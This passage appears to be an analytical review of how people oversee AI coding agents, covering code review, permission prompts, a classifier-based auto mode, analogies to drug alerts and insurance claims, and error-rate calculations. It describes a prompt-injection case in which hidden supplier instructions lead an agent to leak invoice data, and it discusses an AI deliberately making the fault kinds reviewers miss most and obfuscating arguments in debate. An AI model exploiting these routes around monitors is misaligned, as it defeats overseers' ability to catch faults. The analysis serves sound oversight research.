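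The new reviews may also not be independent. In an average project, the person who had set the agent to work was the only human in the discussion of 40% of the agent's pull requests. For human-written pull requests, the author was the only human in 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the agent is regarded as the author and that person as an independent reviewer, but less if the agent is regarded as a tool and that person as an author checking their own work.

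### Growing review loads

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. By the end of the period studied, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

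| Share of all pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Nearly all the extra reviewing was therefore silent approval, as if people had a fixed amount of time for criticism.

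He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, and engineers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after an AI-written change. The AI reviewers may have made up for the missing human comments, or those comments may have prevented few serious faults. But most bugs never lead anyone to reverse a change, and the study had no records of outages or other failures.

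Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found similar strains at a larger company, where they interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Compared with the time before AI-written code, 60% of respondents said they met oversized pull requests more often, and 13% less often. Some 47% said that reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common, while 19% said they had become less common. Code review was more mentally draining than before for 56% of respondents.

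Interviewees also said they used to save attention by looking less closely at work from colleagues with a good record, but they can no longer tell how much of a change the colleague has read. One said that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's.

Most respondents at this company who used AI reviewers thought that the tools improved the quality and speed of their reviews, yet users found it slightly harder to keep up than non-users did. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to use the tools, rather than the other way around. Records from GitHub suggest that the tools can also add work. After projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). This may be partly because both people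 and bots submitted more pull requests afterwards.

AI-written code may also take more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of exchange when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code.

### Fatigue and polished code

Besides their GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads in which practitioners discuss code review and AI. An AI model labelled the passages, and the researchers used the labels to build a theory of how coding agents affect review.

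Many of the writers describe fatigue. One felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-written code than after twice as long writing code. Others say that reviewers facing too many pull requests begin to skim, and then to approve changes they haven't examined.

A second complaint is that AI-written code looks good even when it is wrong. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". This problem would differ from fatigue. Tired reviewers stop looking, and a rest or a lighter load might restore their performance. But if faulty code looks as tidy as sound code, even someone who reads every line will find it harder to tell them apart, which is a loss of sensitivity in the terms of signal detection theory. A rested reviewer would then need evidence beyond the code's appearance, such as a test that exposes the fault.

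Some practitioners are more sceptical of code that looks polished. One treats AI-written code like the work of an overconfident junior developer and reads each line as a puzzle. Agarwal and colleagues propose that such scepticism can compensate for the code's misleading appearance, though it slows reviews.

These accounts are good sources of hypotheses but poor evidence of how common each problem is. People with strong views are more likely to write accounts like these, some of the writers work for companies that sell review tools, and an AI may have written some of them.

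### The case for replacing human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that software teams should stop requiring a person to review every change, because people cannot reliably find subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible AI-written code, and their approval therefore gives false assurance. Monperrus also argues that as AI agents write code faster, the review queue grows and the reviews get worse. Independent AI agents would review the code instead. People would step in when an agent was uncertain or a change was risky, and they would still make decisions about new architecture and about code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

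The records from the company with the doubling target give good support to the claim about keeping up. The claim about false assurance is less well supported than it appears. Monperrus cites Czerwonka and colleagues for both the unreliability of human reviewers and the rubber-stamping of agents' code, but their paper describes the content of comments, not detection rates, and was published in 2015, long before coding agents existed. The experiments with planted defects are better evidence, since reviewers in them often missed at least half of the faults.

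The argument also depends on AI agents being good reviewers. Part of Monperrus's evidence is that they resolve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported on GitHub. But those tasks start from a description of what is wrong, whereas a reviewer has to notice the fault unprompted. Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and that hidden instructions in the code could manipulate it. The remedies Monperrus suggests include requiring several different models to agree and using specialised models for security.

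*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of what people catch and AI reviewers miss. The researchers collected 1,912 valid concerns that people had raised about changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run. They then had three AI reviewers examine the same changes with access to the whole project. Codex raised 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they raised 6.9%.

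The AI reviewers did best on problems they could check, such as an outdated fact or a command that wouldn't run. Their comments rarely addressed whether a rule should exist at all. In one case, a person pointed out that a file mentioned a folder that did not exist, while OpenCode's review praised the file's handling of that folder. Where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, so the missed concerns were not trivial.

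These results do not show that people are 25 times better at reviewing, because every concern on the list came from a person. People would therefore score 100% by definition, and an AI reviewer got no credit for finding a genuine problem that everyone else had overlooked. Effort also affected the results, since about a third of Codex's reviews were brief dismissals that did not engage with the file. Newer models have since outperformed those tested.

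Instruction files are also hard to review, because no automatic test can establish whether a sentence of advice is right. Yang and colleagues cite much better results for AI reviewers on ordinary code. In one benchmark, individual tools found 20% to 32% of the known concerns, and in another the best tool scored 73% to 77%. These results differ too much for either benchmark to give a dependable detection rate.

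Human reviewers caught more in the instruction files when they checked them, but they often didn't. In the full set of 2,870 pull requests, about 72% of the changes to instruction files drew no substantive criticism from any reviewer, human or AI. In a third of the pull requests, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file.

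## Approving a long stream of small requests

Permission prompts in AI coding tools are about as close as everyday software comes to having a person approve each small step of an AI's work. Unlike a pull request, which reaches its reviewer when the work is finished, a prompt interrupts the work. Before an AI coding agent deletes a folder or installs a package, it shows the user the command, and the user allows it, refuses it, or tells the tool to stop asking about commands of that kind. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding tool by default asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users of such a tool can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

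### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people review permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

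The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges each command in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to spot too.

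Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

Part of the fall may still come from differences between people. Anthropic says that the swap came partway through the session, but not whether its timing was random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have been more likely to see the dangerous one late, and they might have missed it at any point. Random timing would reduce the effect of these differences but not remove it, because only people with long sessions can see a late swap. Anthropic also gives no margins of error for the 17% and the 5%.

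Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the detection rate of about one in seven could mean that every tester read one prompt in seven, or that one tester in seven read every prompt. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity and criterion are unknown.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Someone with real files at risk would know which folders matter and might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a user whom nobody evaluates.

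Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the test when announcing that auto mode would become the default for many of its customers. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a less favourable earlier test, in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The company concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

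Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's records of real sessions. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The figures also depend on an AI model's grading.

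Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or a software package take control of the agent. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach anything they could damage or leak, so that less depends on either the person or the classifier.

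### What users do with real prompts

Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts in August 2026, up from 93% in March. The increase could mean that people had become less careful, that the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or that different people were using the tool.

The 97% covers only the prompts that people still saw, and many users have turned off some or all prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules are very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

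Experienced users more often let an agent run without approving its actions, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work by the agent between the user's messages) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

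The interruptions are weak evidence that users can stop dangerous commands, though. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user has time to stop a slow agent, but a deletion may finish before the user has read the command.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a faster way to work.

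The same people say they pay more attention to riskier requests. About 77% say they check more closely when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. Salerno and colleagues had no records of what respondents actually approved, and the low detection rate in Anthropic's test suggests that people may overestimate how careful they are.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code often approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, from reading secret files to using the internet. About 64% said that they often approve at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.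 Careful code review can miss the resulting harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

### Whether fewer, larger decisions help

Before starting work, Claude Code can show the user a plan. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single requests, and Anthropic suggests that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user would object to 3% of steps, independently of one another. A plan of 16 steps would then contain at least one bad step 39% of the time, so a user who gave each step no more attention than a single request would still reject plans at the observed rate. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started the task. To find out whether people examine plans more closely, researchers would have to plant the same fault in a plan and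 in a single request.

Setting a rule in advance is another way to replace many small decisions with a few larger ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things.

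The group that decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive ones. The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer, although it faced an average of only 11 prompts instead of 18. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions one at a time. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules.

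Fewer prompts did not make people stricter here. Having rules in place may have made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't test that. Some of the difference could also come from recruitment, because Yan added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment. Some approvals were arguably not mistakes. One "excessive" action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people without rules allowed. That group blocked 68% of the other "excessive" actions.

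Checking an agent's work partway through a job can save time, though nobody knows whether it catches more mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes. Checks at a few well-chosen points cut the time to finish by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, because people caught mistakes before the agent had built on them. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. But one participant in an earlier part of the study said they would rather do the work themselves than check every step.

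### Prompts that do not show the danger

A user can read a prompt carefully and still be unable to see what is wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports, and users switching approvals off contributed to 80. These figures count only things that went wrong, so they don't show how often either problem occurs in ordinary use.

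Sometimes the danger in a request comes from earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request itself is wrong.

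One study gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval prompt showed. With an ordinary short description, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 24% when the prompt also repeated the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one.

More information accounts for most of that improvement. A third group saw the same facts as a chronological list of events and approved 32.5% of unsafe requests. The combined statement did about eight points better than the list, but that gap could be due to chance (the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more). When the violation depended on a link across several steps, the list and the statement did equally badly, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

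Reviewers also take longer to decide when the prompts are better. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the combined statement. At 33 seconds each, the 4,000 tool calls in Moonshot's twelve-hour job would take a reviewer about 37 hours.

The detection rates in these experiments are far higher than in Anthropic's.

| Study | Share of requests that were unsafe | Unsafe requests stopped | Sound requests refused |
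|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, a decision on every action | 7 in 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 1 in 2 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined statement | 1 in 2 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Anthropic's commands were supposed to be obvious, so the requests' difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The pattern fits the laboratory finding that people miss more when targets are rare. But the studies also differ in session length and participants, and none varied the share of unsafe requests.

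The fuller prompt seems to have made people somewhat better at telling unsafe requests from sound ones, and much readier to refuse. In signal detection terms, calculated from the pooled rates, d′ (sensitivity) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the combined statement, and the criterion (here, the bias toward approving) fell from about 0.8 to 0.2.

### Drug alerts and browser warnings

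Hospital software interrupts doctors in a similar way when a prescription might harm the patient. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a research review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

An override can be correct, and an expert can judge whether it was by reading the patient's records. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues judged 53% of overrides appropriate. The share ranged from 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings.

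The design of a web browser's warning about a dangerous site greatly affects whether people heed it. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), found that people clicked through about a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty security certificates, but 70% of Chrome's. In research cited by both Wu and colleagues and Salerno and colleagues, people paid less attention to security warnings as they saw more of them.

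### Insurance claims signed in batches

American health insurers usually have a doctor review a claim before they refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used software to pick out claims for tests and treatments that it didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. In two months of 2022, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals, and one doctor signed 121,000 of them.

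Here the reviewer's easy answer was to refuse payment, so a "miss" would be a doctor signing an incorrect refusal. In one such case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency until an outside doctor found it medically necessary.

Tiredness cannot explain a 1.2-second review. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the work on the system, said that properly reviewing a cheap claim cost more than paying it. Former executives said processing a refusal cost up to a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A full review of each claim could have used up the entire saving.

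Cigna disputed the report, telling ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. Cigna (2023) later said the process speeds up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On a fact page about the process, Cigna describes software that matches codes against its published coverage policies, and says doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the company also said that the review takes place after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra even after a refusal, and that the process uses neither AI nor an algorithm.

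None of these figures shows the share of refusals that were wrong. ProPublica later reported on a letter in which the chair of a congressional committee noted that people in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of those refusals were overturned on appeal. But advance approval is a different process from the batch refusals, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal the batch refusals.

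### Worn-out attention or a sensible saving of effort

The usual explanation for careless approvals is fatigue or habit. Gomes and McPeak, who introduced an automated reviewer for the coding tool Cursor, argue that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. On this account, reviewers want to catch dangerous requests but fail to keep paying attention.

Cormac Herley argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ignoring security advice is often rational, because following it takes a little effort every time and very rarely prevents harm. One of Herley's examples was certificate warnings, nearly all of which appeared to be false alarms.

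The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that careful reading catches half of the dangerous ones. Reading is then worth the time only if an average dangerous command would cause more than about 83 hours of extra work. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the figure is about eight hours. Deleting a production database could easily cause more work than that, and overwriting a draft would cause far less. In Anthropic's usage data, published in February 2026, only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public service appeared irreversible, although an AI model made that estimate.

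Saving time this way is sensible only if the person deciding also bears the consequences. Cigna saved its doctors' time, but the patient had to pay the bill or appeal. A developer who approves a command without reading it may be risking an employer's or a customer's data.

The two explanations make different predictions. If people are saving effort, they should read more carefully when more is at stake. Some survey evidence fits this, such as people's reports that they pay extra attention to deletions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the share of people who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secret files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

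Other answers in the same survey fit poorly with the idea that developers weigh the risks when deciding how closely to review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported more approvals without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action. People who were weighing the risks should have been more careful in both cases. But these are self-reports, and those who know most about the risks may also be the most honest about their habits.

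In Anthropic's test, detection fell during a session even though the danger stayed the same, as we would expect if attention wears out. But the testers could have been saving effort, because people who have seen 50 harmless prompts have good reason to expect that the next will be harmless too. They also had nothing at stake, so approving everything would have been the easiest course from the start.

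Evidence from hospitals is similarly mixed. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to accept a reminder when they received more reminders during a patient's visit and when more of those were repeats. But a heavier workload alone had no clear effect, and responses to a newly introduced alert didn't decline over time. This pattern looks more like clinicians learning which messages contain nothing new than like general exhaustion.

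A better test would randomise when the dangerous prompt appears and give some testers a break just before it. Rest should restore their attention, as it did in Mackworth's experiments, without giving them a new reason to expect danger. Offering some testers a bonus that they would lose by approving a dangerous command would show whether they can read carefully when they have a reason to. If detection stayed near 5% late in a session despite a large bonus, saving effort would be a poor explanation for the missed commands.

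## How error rates combine over thousands of steps

Researchers proposed having people judge AI work in small pieces several years before coding agents began asking permission for each command. The aim was to train AI on work too large or too specialised for a person to judge as a whole. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes one version, called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of an AI model answer them, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions.

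Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a program instead of a person to split the puzzles up. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But they pointed out that this gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, asks readers to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 fast copies of themselves to delegate to, each with 100 assistants of its own. Factored cognition means breaking thought down in this way into many small, mostly independent tasks for people who don't need to know the big picture.

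Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, tested how well people judge single steps of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported that claim with an argument made of smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Other people then judged one step at a time, without seeing the other steps. At least four people judged each step, and the whole argument failed if any step failed.

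The 49 arguments had only about four steps each. With one way of combining the judgments, the method accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. With settings the researchers picked afterwards to avoid accepting false claims, it accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

An argument fails if any one of its steps is rejected, so the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound argument grows quickly with its length. If mistaken rejections were spread evenly over the steps, rejecting half of the true claims would mean a false alarm rate of about 15% per step. At that rate, a sound argument of 20 steps would pass about 4% of the time. False alarms do less damage when an agent can redo the rejected step.

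In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried splitting on a larger scale. They trained a model to summarise passages of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each piece without reading the book. Having them read it first would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment. The final summaries were as good as human-written ones for about 5% of books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context.

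It is still unclear how widely this approach applies. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls it an open question which tasks people can usefully split. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. Permission prompts also divide work into pieces, but the pieces are the commands the agent happens to run, which nobody designed to be easy to judge.

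### The basic calculation

Suppose a job has n steps, each step is faulty with probability e, and the reviewer misses a share m of the faults. Each step then has a probability e·m of producing a missed fault, so the expected number of missed faults is n·e·m.

If what happens at one step has no bearing on the others, the chance of getting through all n steps without an escape is:

chance of no escapes = (1 − e·m)^n

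If an agent gets 1% of 5,000 steps wrong and the reviewer misses a quarter of the faults, then on average the agent makes 50 faults and 12.5 of them escape. The chance that none escapes is about four in a million. For a 95% chance that none escapes, the reviewer could miss only about 0.1% of faults. That matches the lowest error rate that See and colleagues cite for inspection, which applies to very simple tasks with obvious faults.

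The following table gives the chance that no fault escapes in 5,000 steps.

| Share of faults missed | 1% of steps faulty | 0.1% faulty | 0.01% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | practically zero | 0.7% | 61% |
| 86% (the testers in Anthropic's experiment) | practically zero | 1.3% | 65% |
| 50% | practically zero | 8% | 78% |
| 25% | 4 in a million | 29% | 88% |
| 1% | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
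| 0.1% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

If an agent gets one step in 100 wrong, a job of 5,000 steps is likely to end up free of faults only if the reviewer catches nearly all of them. If the agent gets one step in 10,000 wrong, its accuracy alone gives the job a 61% chance of being free of faults, and a reviewer who catches three-quarters of the faults raises this to 88%.

Review also produces false alarms and takes time, which these figures don't include. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a 5,000-step job with 1% faulty steps produces about 99 false alarms, compared with 37 or 38 real catches. At 16 seconds per decision, the median for the short prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the 5,000 decisions take 22 hours. If sorting out each rejection takes five minutes, that adds about 11 hours.

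The reviewer's workload hardly falls as the agent improves. When the agent makes one fault per 10,000 steps, the reviewer still spends 22 hours per job on decisions and about eight on false alarms, but catches a fault in fewer than half of the jobs. That is about 80 hours of work for every fault caught.

### Rarer faults and more misses

The table assumes that a reviewer misses the same share of faults however rare they are, which the laboratory evidence contradicts. Applied to 5,000 steps, the miss rates from the baggage-screening experiment that Kunar and colleagues describe give:

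| Steps that are faulty | Faults | Share missed | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 7% | 175 |
| 1% | 50 | 30% | 15 |

The agent makes fifty times fewer faults, but only about twelve times fewer get past the reviewer, because the reviewer has become less effective.

This loss has a limit, because the most a reviewer can miss is every fault. If the fault rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, missed faults would drop from 15 per job to at most 0.5, even if the reviewer by then caught nothing. A better agent would therefore still leave fewer faults in the finished work, though the reviewer might have almost no effect on the result.

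Tests of reviewers can mislead for the same reason. Someone who measured the 7% miss rate in a test where half the items were faulty, and then applied it to a job where 1% of the steps are faulty, would expect 3.5 missed faults instead of 15. The two miss rates come from searching pictures for tools, so they show how large this mistake can be, but not what would happen with commands or code.

### When the assumptions fail

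The formula for expected escapes holds even if the steps are not independent, but the formula for the chance of a clean job does not. Suppose one step in 1,000 contains a fault, and a reviewer misses 5% of faults on good days and 45% on bad days, with equal numbers of each. The average miss rate is 25%, so the expected number of escapes over 5,000 steps is still 1.25. But the chance of a clean job is 78% on a good day and 11% on a bad one, which averages 44%, well above the 29% in the table. When a reviewer's misses cluster, more jobs are clean and the others contain more faults.

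A different kind of dependence increases the number of escapes. Steps that are difficult for the agent may also be difficult for the reviewer. Suppose that a tenth of the steps are difficult and contain 90% of the faults, and that the reviewer misses 60% of faults in difficult steps and 15% in easy ones. An experiment that planted faults evenly across all the steps would find a miss rate of about 20%. At that rate, about ten faults would escape in a job with 50, but the real number would be about 28.

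The basic calculation also assumes that a rejected step comes back correct. If a share g of the replacements for faulty steps are faulty too, and the reviewer judges each replacement afresh, the share of faults that eventually escape is:

m / (1 − (1 − m)·g)

If the reviewer misses 25% of faults and half of the replacements are faulty, 40% of the original faults end up in the finished work, raising the number of escapes from 12.5 to 20. If the agent always sent back a faulty replacement and the reviewer kept checking, every fault would eventually get through. A reviewer who remembers why they rejected a step would do better. Redoing sound steps after false alarms matters much less, because 99 extra steps at a 1% fault rate add about one fault.

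Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Many escapes do little harm, so a job can succeed with several of them. If only one escape in 20 is serious, the 12.5 escapes include about 0.6 serious ones. The chance of no serious escapes is then 54%, compared with four in a million for no escapes at all. Whether 54% is good enough depends on the work, since a summary with a wrong date is still useful but a deleted database may not be recoverable.

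Later steps may also expose earlier faults, as when a program crashes because of a bad line that the reviewer approved. But they would have to expose about 99.6% of the 12.5 escaped faults to give a 95% chance of a clean result. Some faults spread before anyone notices. If an agent misreads a figure and then calculates correctly with it, a reviewer who sees only the later steps finds nothing wrong with them.

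The formulas leave out faults in how the steps fit together. In one of Ought's arguments, the main claim was that Roger Ebert was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and expressed excitement that the film was spreading. They seemed to support the main claim, but Ebert was pleased to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread.

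The judges missed this even though one of the steps was to check whether the smaller claims, if true, supported the main one. Ought found that overlooking missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine cases in which the method accepted a false claim. When a person approves an agent's commands one at a time, there is usually no step for checking whether the commands together do what the user wanted.

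Giving people the full list of steps does not stop them from missing errors. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked an agent's work from a long display of its steps and summaries, and missed small errors that had a large effect. Focusing on the steps gave them useful context, but it could also make them feel justified in relying on the agent too much.

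### Faults by chance and faults by choice

An average miss rate describes how reviewers perform on faults that occur by chance. Suppose there are five kinds of fault, and a reviewer misses 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 70% of them respectively. If an agent makes all five kinds equally often, the reviewer will miss 25% of its faults on average. But an AI system with an aim that the user did not share could choose to make only the kind that is hardest to catch, and the reviewer would then miss 70%.

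The number of steps would also matter much less, because a system deliberately introducing a particular fault would need to do so only once. The chance of stopping that fault would be 30% whether the job had 50 steps or 5,000, and the agent's low fault rate on everything else would not improve it.

Training could produce a similar result without any hidden aim. If a model earns a reward whenever a person approves its work, it loses the reward for faults people catch and keeps it for those they miss. Over time, this could leave the model with fewer faults overall but a larger share that people can't see. A miss rate measured on one model's faults may therefore be too low for a model trained on human approval.

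A system that controls how the work is split can make the pieces hard to judge. This problem came up in research on debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their dispute to one small point that a person can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw, even if both know there is one. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and report that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

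Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to find the flaw in an argument. One system splits the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The first must then show that one of the estimates is wrong. If neither system can locate the flaw, the method rejects the argument. It also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions would be overturned by small changes in the estimates for the parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, because human judgments are imprecise and people should distrust any conclusion that depends on small differences in them.

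### Checking a sample

A person who cannot review 5,000 steps can check a few hundred at random. If 1% of steps are faulty, the chance that 300 random steps include no faults is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding no faults in 300 steps therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 1%.

This assumes that the reviewer catches every fault in the sample. If the reviewer misses a quarter of them, the same clean result shows only that the fault rate is below about 1.3%. At the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, the limit would be about 7%.

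Even the 1% limit allows 50 faults in a job of 5,000 steps. If only one step is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 6% chance of including it, and the reviewer would have to check 4,750 steps to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling lets a reviewer estimate an agent's reliability with few checks, but it does little to protect a job that a single bad step can ruin.

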